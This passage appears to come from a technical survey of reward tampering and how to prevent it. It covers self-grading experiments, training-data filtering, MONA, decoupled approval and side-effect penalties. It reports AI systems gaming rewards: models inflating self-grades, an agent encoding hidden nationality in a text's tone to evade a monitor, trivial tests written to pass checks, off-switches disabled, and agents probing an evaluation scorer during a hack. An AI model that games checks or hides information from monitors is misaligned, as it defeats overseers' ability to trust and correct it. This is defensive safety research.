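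Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. While the robot works, its network processes the trash, the can and the movement of its arm, so training strengthens those computations. Later the robot becomes capable enough to understand the button. Pressing it would train the robot to press buttons and make it less likely to put trash away. If the robot has learned to aim at putting trash away, it therefore has a reason not to press the button. The current-RF agents of Everitt and colleagues reason in much the same way, since they use their current reward function to judge any plan to change it.

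Turner argues that although training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward. For example, if an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim for it.

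Some textbook algorithms are guaranteed to find the policy with the most reward. Value iteration, for example, estimates the value of every state and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If any state has an enormous reward, the agent eventually heads for it. Turner thinks these theorems have little bearing on real agents, because an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

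Turner agrees that if the robot bumps the button early in training, further training would make it press the button more. He advises keeping the button away from the robot until it can predict what pressing the button would do.

This is a large concession, because in many training setups nobody can keep the button out of the agent's reach. The A2C and Rainbow agents in the tomato world could reach the bucket from the start, and they learned to use it. They may have had only a habit of walking to a certain cell and no interest in reward, but the tomatoes dried out anyway. The difference would matter in a new environment, where an agent with only the habit would look for a bucket and a reward optimiser would look for whatever controls its reward.

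Some people dispute Turner's conclusion. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter. Part of the dispute is about wording, since an algorithm can push a network towards higher reward while the resulting network aims at something else.

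Whether reinforcement learning makes agents optimise for reward is a factual question, and language models make it harder to answer. Turner expected an agent to start thinking about reward only after training had given it other aims. But a language model has learned about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so if it reasons about its grader early on and scores well, training can strengthen that reasoning. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not analysed this case. It has since made him less sceptical that models will come to optimise for reward, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce such models by itself.

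### Models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting's self-grading experiment used a policy-gradient method of the kind Turner discusses. In the *Selfgrade* condition, the reward was the model's grade for its own answer. This fits the assumptions of their proof that tampering increases reward, since the model can always give itself a 1, which always earns the maximum reward. In the *Honest* condition, the model also graded itself, but the reward was an external score. Both conditions used the same prompts, so any difference in grades must come from whether the grades determined the reward.

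Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each run used a single GPU and had 500 rounds, which cycled through 100 examples and updated a small set of added weights.

*Grade inflation* is the average grade minus the average accuracy. In Selfgrade, it was about 0.20 on film reviews, compared with 0.92 on summaries. In Honest, it was near zero or negative on reviews and arithmetic. Africa and Ting conclude that ambiguous tasks encourage more wireheading. But the highest possible grade is 1, so inflation cannot exceed 1 minus the accuracy. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can inflate its grades by at most 0.20. Some of the difference between tasks may therefore reflect how hard each task was.

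Mistral-7B inflated its grades on arithmetic but got 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that more capable models may treat the task and the tampering as two sources of reward. But correct answers earned no reward in Selfgrade, so it seems more likely that training didn't change Mistral's existing arithmetic ability.

The study shows that a common type of training can produce wireheading within a few hundred rounds, but not that either model pursued reward. The models could press Turner's button in every round, and a habit of writing high grades would explain the results. One could test whether a model pursues reward by training it this way and then making the reward depend on some other output. A model that pursued reward would switch to that output as soon as it understood the change, while one with only a habit would keep writing high grades, at least at first.

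More worrying evidence comes from far more capable systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation coordinated a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents seemed driven mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI's offices.

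Their finding is good evidence that capable agents can represent the process that scores them and work hard to learn more about it. It is weaker evidence against Turner. An agent might study a scorer because it cares about the score, or because it has learned to finish whatever task it is given and needs to know what counts as finished. The scorer in an evaluation also may not be the source of reward in training. But the agent's motive hardly matters to designers who hope to keep it ignorant of its reward channel, because an agent that looks for information about its scorer may well find what they left out.

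### Withholding knowledge from a language model

A developer can try to keep knowledge out of a model from the beginning or remove it later. In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) distinguish removing a capability from suppressing it. A suppressed capability is still in the network, and the right prompt or a little more training can bring it back. Training a model to refuse requests mostly suppresses capabilities. Unlearning methods are meant to remove them, but Siddiqui and colleagues cite evidence that these methods often leave traces that let the knowledge re-emerge.

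*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of after-the-fact treatment with filtering the training data. One of the treatments, *circuit breaking*, adds small sets of weights at several layers of the network and trains them. They leave the activations on harmless text as they were, but on harmful text they push the activations in a direction unrelated to the original one, which is meant to scramble the model's processing. A second version also trains the model while an adversary disturbs its activations to bring out the unwanted behaviour.

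Earlier studies had found that several hundred steps or fewer of further training consistently undo such safeguards. In 2023, Jain and colleagues suggested that this happens because fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a capability and leaves the capability in place.

#### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues wanted models that had never learned the material. Their subject was biology that could serve as a stand-in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. They filtered in two stages:

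1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The filter searched every training document for these terms and accepted any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of the documents used in the main phase of training passed.
2. A small classifier, which the researchers had trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read the rest and rejected those it judged too close to the subject.

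The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase and 9.36% from a shorter final phase.

They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models did much worse on questions about the forbidden subject, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. To test how long the ignorance would last, they trained the models further on text about the subject. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the models treated after their initial training.

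Erasure methods do much worse, and many fail after a little retraining. Still, 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the original training data, so someone with more text and computing power could probably keep training the model until it learned the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on biology, not on knowledge of graders or reward, which may be harder to filter. If a document contains two terms from their list, it is fairly likely to be about pathogens. A list for reward channels would have to include words such as "test", "score" and "grade", which appear throughout ordinary writing about software and education. A coding agent also needs to know what a test is to do its job. Siddiqui and colleagues raise this dual-use problem for filtering in general. They add that filtering has to find nearly every relevant document, that a model may infer forbidden facts from permitted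 ones, and that a developer who finds the capability still present has to train the model again.

Wireheading may also require less knowledge than dangerous biology, which consists of many facts that a model could hardly guess. An agent may need just one fact, such as that covering the lens raises the score, and it can learn that from its own environment.

#### Controlling what training changes

Two other techniques control how the network learns from the training data, without changing the data. In *gradient routing*, the developer sets aside part of the network for the unwanted subject. Training examples labelled as concerning that subject update only that part, which the developer deletes after training. The developer hopes that the network will also store most of what it learns from unlabelled examples in that part, because it already handles the subject. If so, the developer would not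 need to find every relevant document.

*Concept ablation* during fine-tuning works on activations. Researchers first look for a direction $v$, of length 1, that the network uses to represent a concept. Throughout fine-tuning, they remove that direction from each activation vector $h$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

If $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (0, 1)$, the result is $(3, 0)$. The network then can't use the concept along this direction to reduce its loss, so it has to learn another way to do the task. The researchers can stop removing the direction after fine-tuning. The aim is to influence what the network learns during fine-tuning while keeping its existing knowledge of the concept.

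This suits reward channels better than permanent erasure in one respect, because the finished model could still discuss graders with a user. But someone has to find the right direction, and the network may also represent the concept along other directions. The method also does nothing about habits that don't depend on the concept. In Selfgrade, for example, a model could learn to end every answer with a high number without ever representing what the number is for.

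### Why graders are hard to keep secret

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in their input, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking partly protected against this, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with dangerous information in the input.

An agent can learn about its grader without an attacker's involvement. Its input often includes the task instructions, the test files and the error messages from its last attempt, all of which contain information about how its work will be judged. A designer can use the harness to hide some of this information, but usually has to show the agent enough to do the task.

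An agent can also learn what its reward depends on by experiment. Suppose a grader awards one point for each of ten superficial features, such as a table or a confident tone. An agent that sees its score can identify all ten in eleven attempts, by making a baseline attempt and then changing one feature at a time, instead of trying all 1,024 combinations. It would need more attempts if the features interacted. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect without deliberate experiment, because the model produces many variations and training strengthens those that score well.

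An agent can even learn from the scores to get round a restriction on what it represents. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a language model reviews loan applications. The model first rewrites the application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten text alone. A second model reads the rewritten text and penalises any hint of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time.

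The rewritten text is in effect a state representation that people can read. Ordinary reinforcement learning soon reduced the penalties to less than 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, but the decisions became better than they could have been without knowledge of nationality. Swapping only the nationalities sharply reduced the agent's reward, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality.

The agent had hidden the applicant's nationality in the tone of the text. In one example, a Welsh and an English teacher both earned \$61,468 a year and spent \$61,113. These figures were described as a very low ratio of debt to income in the Welsh applicant's version, but as leaving very little to spare in the English applicant's.

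Elazar and Goldberg's encoder had evaded its adversary in a similar way, but here the pressure to evade came from reward, and the monitor was a capable language model. Penalising an agent for mentioning its grader might produce the same result, as long as information about the grader helped the agent score higher.

### Leaving the knowledge and removing the incentive

Some remedies let the agent know anything about its reward channel but change what it gains from tampering. The simplest is to stop basing the reward on the agent's own grades, as in the Honest condition of Africa and Ting. That condition doesn't reward accurate self-grades, so it is unsurprising that the models remained overconfident about their summaries.

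Africa and Ting warn that this separation may not be enough for a model that understands its situation. Such a model might inflate its grades because people use them to decide whether to deploy it or which data to train on next. The external grader may also have weaknesses that the agent can still learn to exploit.

#### Judging an action the agent did not take

*Decoupled approval*, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, is meant for cases where the agent's actions can corrupt the feedback. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks for feedback on the other. If the action it carries out corrupts the feedback, the benefit goes to the other action.

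Suppose a robot cleans 90% of the time and tampers with its feedback 10% of the time. An honest judge gives 1 for cleaning and 0 for tampering, and successful tampering changes the mark to 10. The average marks are then:

| Arrangement | Mark for cleaning | Mark for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The judge marks the action the robot carries out | 1 | 10 |
| Separate actions, and tampering turns every mark into 10 | 1.9 | 1 |
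| Separate actions, and tampering gives 10 to tampering and 0 to cleaning | 0.9 | 1 |

With separate actions, cleaning earns more than tampering as long as the corruption raises all marks alike, so training makes tampering rarer. If the corruption is selective (bottom row), the robot earns more for tampering whenever it already tampers more than one time in eleven. Below that rate, honest feedback outweighs the corrupted feedback, and tampering gradually disappears.

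#### Optimising one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues aim at tampering that takes several steps to set up. They call their method *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. An ordinary agent in state $s_i$ learns to choose the action $a_i$ that maximises its present reward plus everything it expects to follow:

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right].$$

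A MONA agent learns to maximise only

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer in advance, because training never credits an action for the later rewards it makes possible. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to influence its present reward and approval, but none to influence later states or rewards. The agent might know how to prepare a future hack, but training gives it no credit for doing so.

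They tried this on the loan task, giving both methods the same feedback. The MONA agent's decisions were about as good as possible without knowing the applicant's nationality, and swapping nationalities didn't change them. The agent no longer got credit in the rewriting step for a good decision in the next step, so it had no incentive to pass on the nationality when it rewrote the application.

In another task, a model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It got reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they covered the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning led it to write correct but trivial tests, which bad code could pass. The MONA agent got less of the reward that the researchers could observe, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests. Both agents tried the hack during training, and only the ordinary one learned it. (The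 researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve, and they think this may have affected the learning in subtle ways.)

#### Blocking the camera in a gridworld

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, involves tampering with a sensor. An agent can push two blocks around a grid and should push just one into a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each block in the hole and loses 0.01 points on every other step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a block go in. If the agent first pushes a block into the camera's line of sight, it can get both blocks into the hole.

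Suppose the honest route takes six steps and blocking the camera takes 20. The honest route gives a total reward of $1 - 5 \times 0.01 = 0.95$, and blocking the camera gives $2 - 18 \times 0.01 = 1.82$, so an agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera. A MONA agent considers only its next step. Pushing a block towards the camera immediately lowers its reward by 0.01, and an overseer who has the honest route in mind sees no progress in that push.

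Most of the gridworld results come from value iteration, which Turner says finds reward wherever it is. The ordinary agent was therefore bound to find the hack if it could look far enough ahead, so the result is weak evidence of how often agents find such hacks in practice. The loan and programming tasks are better evidence, because language models discovered those hacks through policy-gradient training.

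Farquhar and colleagues also varied how far ahead the agent looked and how good the approval was. They calculated the approval from a policy that already did the task properly, then added noise. With perfect approval, looking one step ahead was enough. With noisy approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but if it looked too far, it blocked the camera. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate number of steps gave good behaviour. But a designer who could not detect the hack would have trouble finding that number, because the observed reward goes up when the hack begins.

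#### Where the approval comes from

The approval must not depend on what the action led to. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of the loan task in which a frozen copy of the model made the decision after each rewritten application, and they used the result as the approval. The agent quickly learned to put the nationality back into the tone of the text, because the frozen model responded to it.

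Overseers can get help predicting how useful an action will be, but that help carries risks. A prediction market might be better than a single person at judging how well a rewritten application would work. But if the traders noticed the hidden nationality, they would correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would unknowingly approve the hack. The safest rule is that overseers approve only actions that would help them finish the task themselves, though it also limits the agent most.

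This restriction can prevent an agent from learning good strategies. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it beforehand. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first, except for safety properties where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable.

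MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. The programming agent, for example, could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The cleaning robot could likewise cover its camera in one step. If it spends that step cleaning, it still sees four messes and loses 4 points, but if it covers the lens, it loses nothing. Even a short-sighted robot would therefore cover the lens, unless the overseer's approval favoured cleaning by more than 4 points. An overseer who understands the camera could easily give cleaning that much extra approval, but MONA wouldn't help an overseer who doesn't.

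Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be a severe limit for systems much more capable than people, because such a system might do serious damage in a single step. The system would still have an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

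## Penalising change only in chosen features

An agent can do serious damage without touching its reward channel. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its way. The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but nobody can list everything in a building that a robot might break. A *side-effect penalty* avoids the need for such a list by subtracting points for changes to the world in general.

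Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

The first term is the task reward. The second penalises the distance $d$ between the state the action leads to, $s_{t+1}$, and a *baseline state*, $s'_{t+1}$, such as the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. The weight $\beta$ sets how heavily this distance is penalised. The agent can still change these features if the reward is large enough, so it will break eggs to make an omelette when the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

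The simplest distance adds up the differences in a list of features. Suppose a robot can take a short route, which earns 10 points and breaks a vase, or a long route, which earns 9.5 points and pushes a chair 20 centimetres. The baseline is the room as the robot found it, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Features on the list | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken vases, chair position in metres | 9 | 9.3 | Long |
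| Broken vases, chair position in centimetres | 9 | −10.5 | Short |
| Chair position in metres | 10 | 9.3 | Short |

If the chair's position is measured in centimetres, no value of $\beta$ protects the vase, because the penalty for moving the chair is always twenty times the penalty for breaking the vase. If the vase isn't among the chosen features, there is no penalty for breaking it.

### Billions of variables

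Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, try to make the choice of features matter less by using an enormous number of them. Their AI maximises

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ is the task, $R$ is the AI's impact and $\mu$ is a weight. They put an upper limit on $u$ but none on $R$, so that no gain on the task can pay for unlimited impact.

The baseline is a world in which the AI never switched on. To give that world a real probability, they send the start signal through a noisy stretch of wire that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal gets through. Every possible world with the AI differs from every world without it in the position of some atoms, so they describe each world $w$ by a vector $V_w$ of chosen variables and ignore all other differences. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation of Jupiter's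 moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|.$$

An AI that tried to take over the world would have to keep all these variables near their expected values at once. Armstrong and Levinstein think constraining a superintelligent AI would take millions if not billions of these variables. The variables need no precise meaning. "Closing numbers", for example, can be the signal on a certain wire, whatever that wire carries. Hibbard's goal of keeping John Smith healthy was more demanding, because the designer had to connect it to the right variable in the AI's model.

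$R$ is large when an AI forces the world into one particular condition, because the probability of that condition rises from almost 0 to almost 1. But $R$ can be tiny even when the AI changes a lot, if the change is spread across many conditions. Suppose the world without the AI is equally likely to end up in any of a million conditions, and the world with it in any of a different million. The two futures share no conditions, yet $R$ is only one in a million. Adding up the differences would give 2, the largest possible value. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that softer versions of the formula could work.

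Setting the weight $\mu$ is also difficult. One option is to start with a weight so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But a small reduction might take the AI directly from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There may be no safe setting at all, since the news alone that an AI had acted could affect economic policy or later AI research.

To show how such a system could do useful work, they imagine two AIs aiming a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each calculates one of the two coordinates, assuming the other AI is off, so it expects the laser to miss and counts its own answer as having little impact. With both coordinates, the laser hits the asteroid and deflects it.

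### A million houses and one bit

Amodei and colleagues consider penalising an agent's influence instead of its changes to particular features. One existing measure of influence is *empowerment*, the most information that the agent's choice of actions could carry about the future state of its surroundings. A robot locked in a small room has low empowerment, and giving it a key increases its empowerment.

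Empowerment can be measured without a list of features such as vases and chairs, but it measures how precisely an agent controls the world, not how much difference its actions make. The choice of whether to press a button that cuts off the electricity to a million houses counts as one bit, while the choice among 1,024 harmless gestures counts as ten bits if a bystander writes down which one the agent makes. A penalty on empowerment could also lead an agent to destroy a vase, because doing so removes its option of breaking the vase later.

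### Which states the agent can still reach

Krakovna and colleagues measure change by what becomes impossible. Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$, which is 1 if the agent is already there and falls with the number of steps it needs. In the undiscounted version, the number of steps doesn't matter, only whether the agent can get there. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability over all $N$ possible states $y$:

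$$d = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y} \max\big(0,\, R(s'_t; y) - R(s_t; y)\big).$$

Suppose the state records only which of three vases are intact, so there are eight states. With all three intact, the agent can reach every state. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only four, so the undiscounted penalty is 0.5. Breaking the second vase raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking the third raises it to 0.875. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, reaches its maximum after the first vase, so it gives the agent no reason to spare the others.

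Nobody has to specify that vases are valuable, but the state has to include them. If the designer leaves a vase out, breaking it doesn't make any state unreachable for the agent. The formula also counts every state equally, so Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the distance. In their gridworld sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, which would be irreversible. The researchers call this *interference*. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may engage in *offsetting*. For example, it earns its reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt, then puts the vase back so that it breaks as it would have anyway.

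In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli avoid both by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step. Krakovna and colleagues use a variant of this *stepwise inaction* baseline. The baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase breaks later, but by then the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent is not penalised. A planner can correct for this by simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing after each choice. But inaction may itself be a bad standard. In a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent would not be penalised for spilling it.

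With relative reachability and the stepwise baseline, the agent avoided interference, offsetting and pushing a box irretrievably into a corner. The researchers chose $\beta$ by checking which value did best on a hidden measure of good behaviour. A designer worried about unforeseen side effects would have no such measure. The exact method also compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is intractable beyond gridworlds.

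### Keeping other goals attainable

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), the method in *Conservative Agency*, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most discounted reward the agent could collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Writing $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

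$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose that if the robot does nothing, it could still earn 10 points under a goal about vases and 8 under a goal about reaching the window. If it breaks the vase, those values become 0 and 8. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the penalty is $0.67 \times 10/18$, or about 0.37. If it instead steps away from the window and reduces the 8 to 7.5, the penalty is about 0.02.

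The auxiliary goals don't have to include the right one. Turner and colleagues made reward functions by assigning every state a random number between 0 and 1. In one gridworld, five such functions were enough to prevent the side effect. Their explanation is that breaking things tends to interfere with many goals at once. The method still depends on the state representation, because breaking a vase can change a random reward only if the state includes the vase or something it affects.

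AUP penalises gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve other goals. This gives the agent less reason to avoid shutdown, because disabling an off-switch would greatly increase what it could achieve under almost any goal. A version that planned nine steps ahead left the switch alone and got the best outcome in all five test worlds. A version without planning disabled the switch because its penalty compared only the next step. At a discount factor of 0.996, a penalty that should have been 250 came to 1 before scaling.

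### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test and said that reachability and attainable-utility penalties needed further research before they could handle large, changing worlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried AUP on that test in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*.

SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. Some tasks reward it for building grey patterns and others for removing red cells. Green patterns don't affect the reward, but disturbing them counts as a side effect. The side-effect score is the distance between the green cells at the end and the arrangement they would have had without the agent.

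SafeLife has billions of states, so the researchers couldn't learn what the agent could attain under a separate random reward for each one. Instead, they trained the agent in three stages:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, learned to reduce each view of the game to a single number.
2. That number became the only auxiliary reward. A second network spent a million steps learning how much of it the agent could obtain after each action.
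3. The agent trained on its task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty for changing that obtainable amount. The weight $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

Nobody told the system that green cells mattered. The researchers compared it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
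| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

A crude hand-designed penalty counts the cells that differ from the starting state. It caused fewer side effects than AUP when the agent removed red cells and when there were more green cells, though the agent earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned no reward, because much of the change being penalised was change the agent hadn't caused.

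AUP did worse with four or eight auxiliary rewards than with one, the opposite of what had happened in the gridworlds. Encodings with more than one number generally led to more side effects, probably because the resulting auxiliary rewards were harder to learn. As the researchers raised the final $\lambda$ above 0.5, the agent eventually stopped moving. They suspect that one auxiliary reward was enough because damage reduces the attainable value of many goals at once, but they couldn't explain why adding more made results worse.

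In the main comparison, the researchers tested the agents on their training levels. In a separate test with a new level every episode, AUP still caused fewer side effects than PPO. The score covers only green cells, so the experiment shows that a learned feature can protect something nobody specified, but not that it protects everything people care about.

### Penalties for language agents

Choosing the penalty's weight has remained difficult. *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that even with a correct measure of impact, a high weight produces inaction and a low one allows unintended harm. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the weight adjust itself. Their agent picks the action that maximises

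$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)|,$$

where $U$ is its own score for the action, $a_0$ is a cautious default and each $q_i$ is a score from some overseer. After each step, the weight changes by

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the harm observed, $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of harm and $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment. If both $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are 0.1, one violation raises the weight by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01. The weight therefore holds steady when one step in ten is a violation.

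They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures with labels for unethical acts. Five small language models scored each option for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. In one game, a more capable model acting without oversight had a violation rate of 21.5%. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the reward did not drop. With a target of 5%, the rate fell to 6.2%, but the reward dropped from 54.0 to 39.5. In a separate coding experiment, a stronger model was instructed to insert security flaws, and weaker models also kept its rate of doing so close to the chosen one.

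The overseers' judgments are learned, but people still chose the five topics. The method also needs a safe default action and a reliable report of harm after each step. It controls a long-run average, so Overman and Bayati say it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

Other recent work reuses or simplifies these penalties. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts an AUP-style penalty but counts only negative effects. In the earlier gridworlds, an agent using a version of AUP that counted only losses disabled its off-switch. *RLVP* (2026) penalises specified harmful steps, such as a shell command that deletes files or a database. On one benchmark, this reduced harmful actions about sixfold. However, the small model rarely finished its tasks with or without the penalty, so the result is little evidence of how much such caution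 would hinder a capable agent.

Software tools for language agents already come with a short list of features that a penalty could use. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a provider mark a tool as read-only, destructive, idempotent (repeating a call has no further effect) or open-world. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that the specification treats these labels as advisory. A penalty based on them would miss any damage done with a tool wrongly marked read-only.

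### A rule with its own features

A designer may be able to state a safety rule using features that the agent's own representation lacks. In *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020), the agent has one set of features for its task, and the *restraining bolt*, which limits the agent's behaviour, has another set for the rule.

The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. An algorithm turns it into an automaton, a small machine that keeps track of how far the agent has complied. At each step, the bolt extracts its own features from the world and updates the automaton. The agent receives only the automaton's state and some extra reward. If $q'_i$ is the new state of the automaton for rule $i$, and $F_i$ is the set of states in which the agent has satisfied that rule, the total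 reward is

$$R_{\text{task}} + \sum_{i:\, q'_i \in F_i} r_i.$$

One of their tests used the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The agent's features were the paddle's position and the ball's position and direction. The rule was to clear the columns of bricks from left to right, which requires information about which bricks remain, and only the bolt had that information. For a wall of three columns, the automaton could signal to the agent that it had cleared zero, one, two or three columns in order, or had broken the rule. The same bolt worked on two agents, one that could only move and one that could also fire at the bricks.

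De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the best policy for the combined reward by using ordinary reinforcement learning on its own features plus the automaton's state. Nobody has to translate between the two representations. The rule can therefore stay in terms people can inspect even if the agent's features are learned and unreadable. A designer can also change the rule without redesigning the agent.

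The designer must still write the rule, choose the size of the extra reward and build a reliable extractor for the rule's features. In another test, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party and must not give alcohol to minors. The bolt needs each guest's identity and age as input, for which the researchers suggest commercial face recognition. The robot never learns who is a minor, but in the simulation two people sat in fixed places, so it could learn where not to bring alcohol. If they swapped seats after training, the robot would probably serve alcohol to the wrong person. Because the bolt works through reward, an agent will break the rule whenever doing so brings enough task reward.

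### Little change outside the agent

Amodei and colleagues treat side effects and reward hacking as separate problems, but a penalty for side effects can make wireheading more attractive. The robot that covered its camera scored 0, compared with −10 for cleaning up five messes. If it also lost 1 point for each object in the room that it changed, cleaning would score −15, because removing five messes counts as five changes, while covering the lens would still score 0. The designer could exempt messes and add a penalty of more than 10 points for covering the camera, but would have to think of the camera first. Armstrong and Levinstein's variables may not help, because they leave out anything too closely connected with the AI, which probably includes its own memory.

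Penalties based on reachability do little to deter tampering that the agent can undo. If the robot can remove the cloth, the undiscounted version of relative reachability doesn't penalise it for covering the lens, and AUP penalises it only slightly. Turner and colleagues prove that, for auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1, the values of two states differ by at most 1 if the agent can move between them in one step in either direction. At the discount factor they used in SafeLife, a value can be as high as 33, so the penalty for covering the lens is at most about 3% of that. The penalty for permanently smashing the camera could be much larger if the auxiliary rewards depend on its image.

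These penalties are more useful for limiting what an agent might do after it starts wireheading. Ring and Orseau argued that a deluded agent may try to protect itself from interference. Seizing its own power supply would increase its ability to achieve many goals, and AUP penalises such gains. The agent might then leave its surroundings alone while keeping the cloth over its lens.

Simply raising the weight may not work either. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tested penalties multiplied by up to 20 in scored environments where language models searched for loopholes. The paper reports that stronger penalties, like other restraints on training, narrowed or slowed the search without fundamentally changing what the models were optimising.

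The penalty is also part of the reward channel. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the AI calculates $R$ itself and might alter the calculation or the processing of its inputs. In theory, a low-impact AI should try to remain one, but they do not find this argument fully reassuring. If a robot's penalty depends on its camera image, covering the lens hides broken vases as well as messes, so the penalty gives the robot another reason to cover the lens. If an agent hid its violations from Overman and Bayati's controller, the weight would fall step by step, giving the agent more freedom.

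A restraining bolt with its own camera avoids part of this problem, because the bolt's camera still shows the room after the robot covers its own lens. The designer could also write a rule against covering the robot's lens. But the bolt enforces that rule through extra reward, so a robot that can reach the bolt's camera has a reason to tamper with it too.

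## The argument that hand-designed features do not scale

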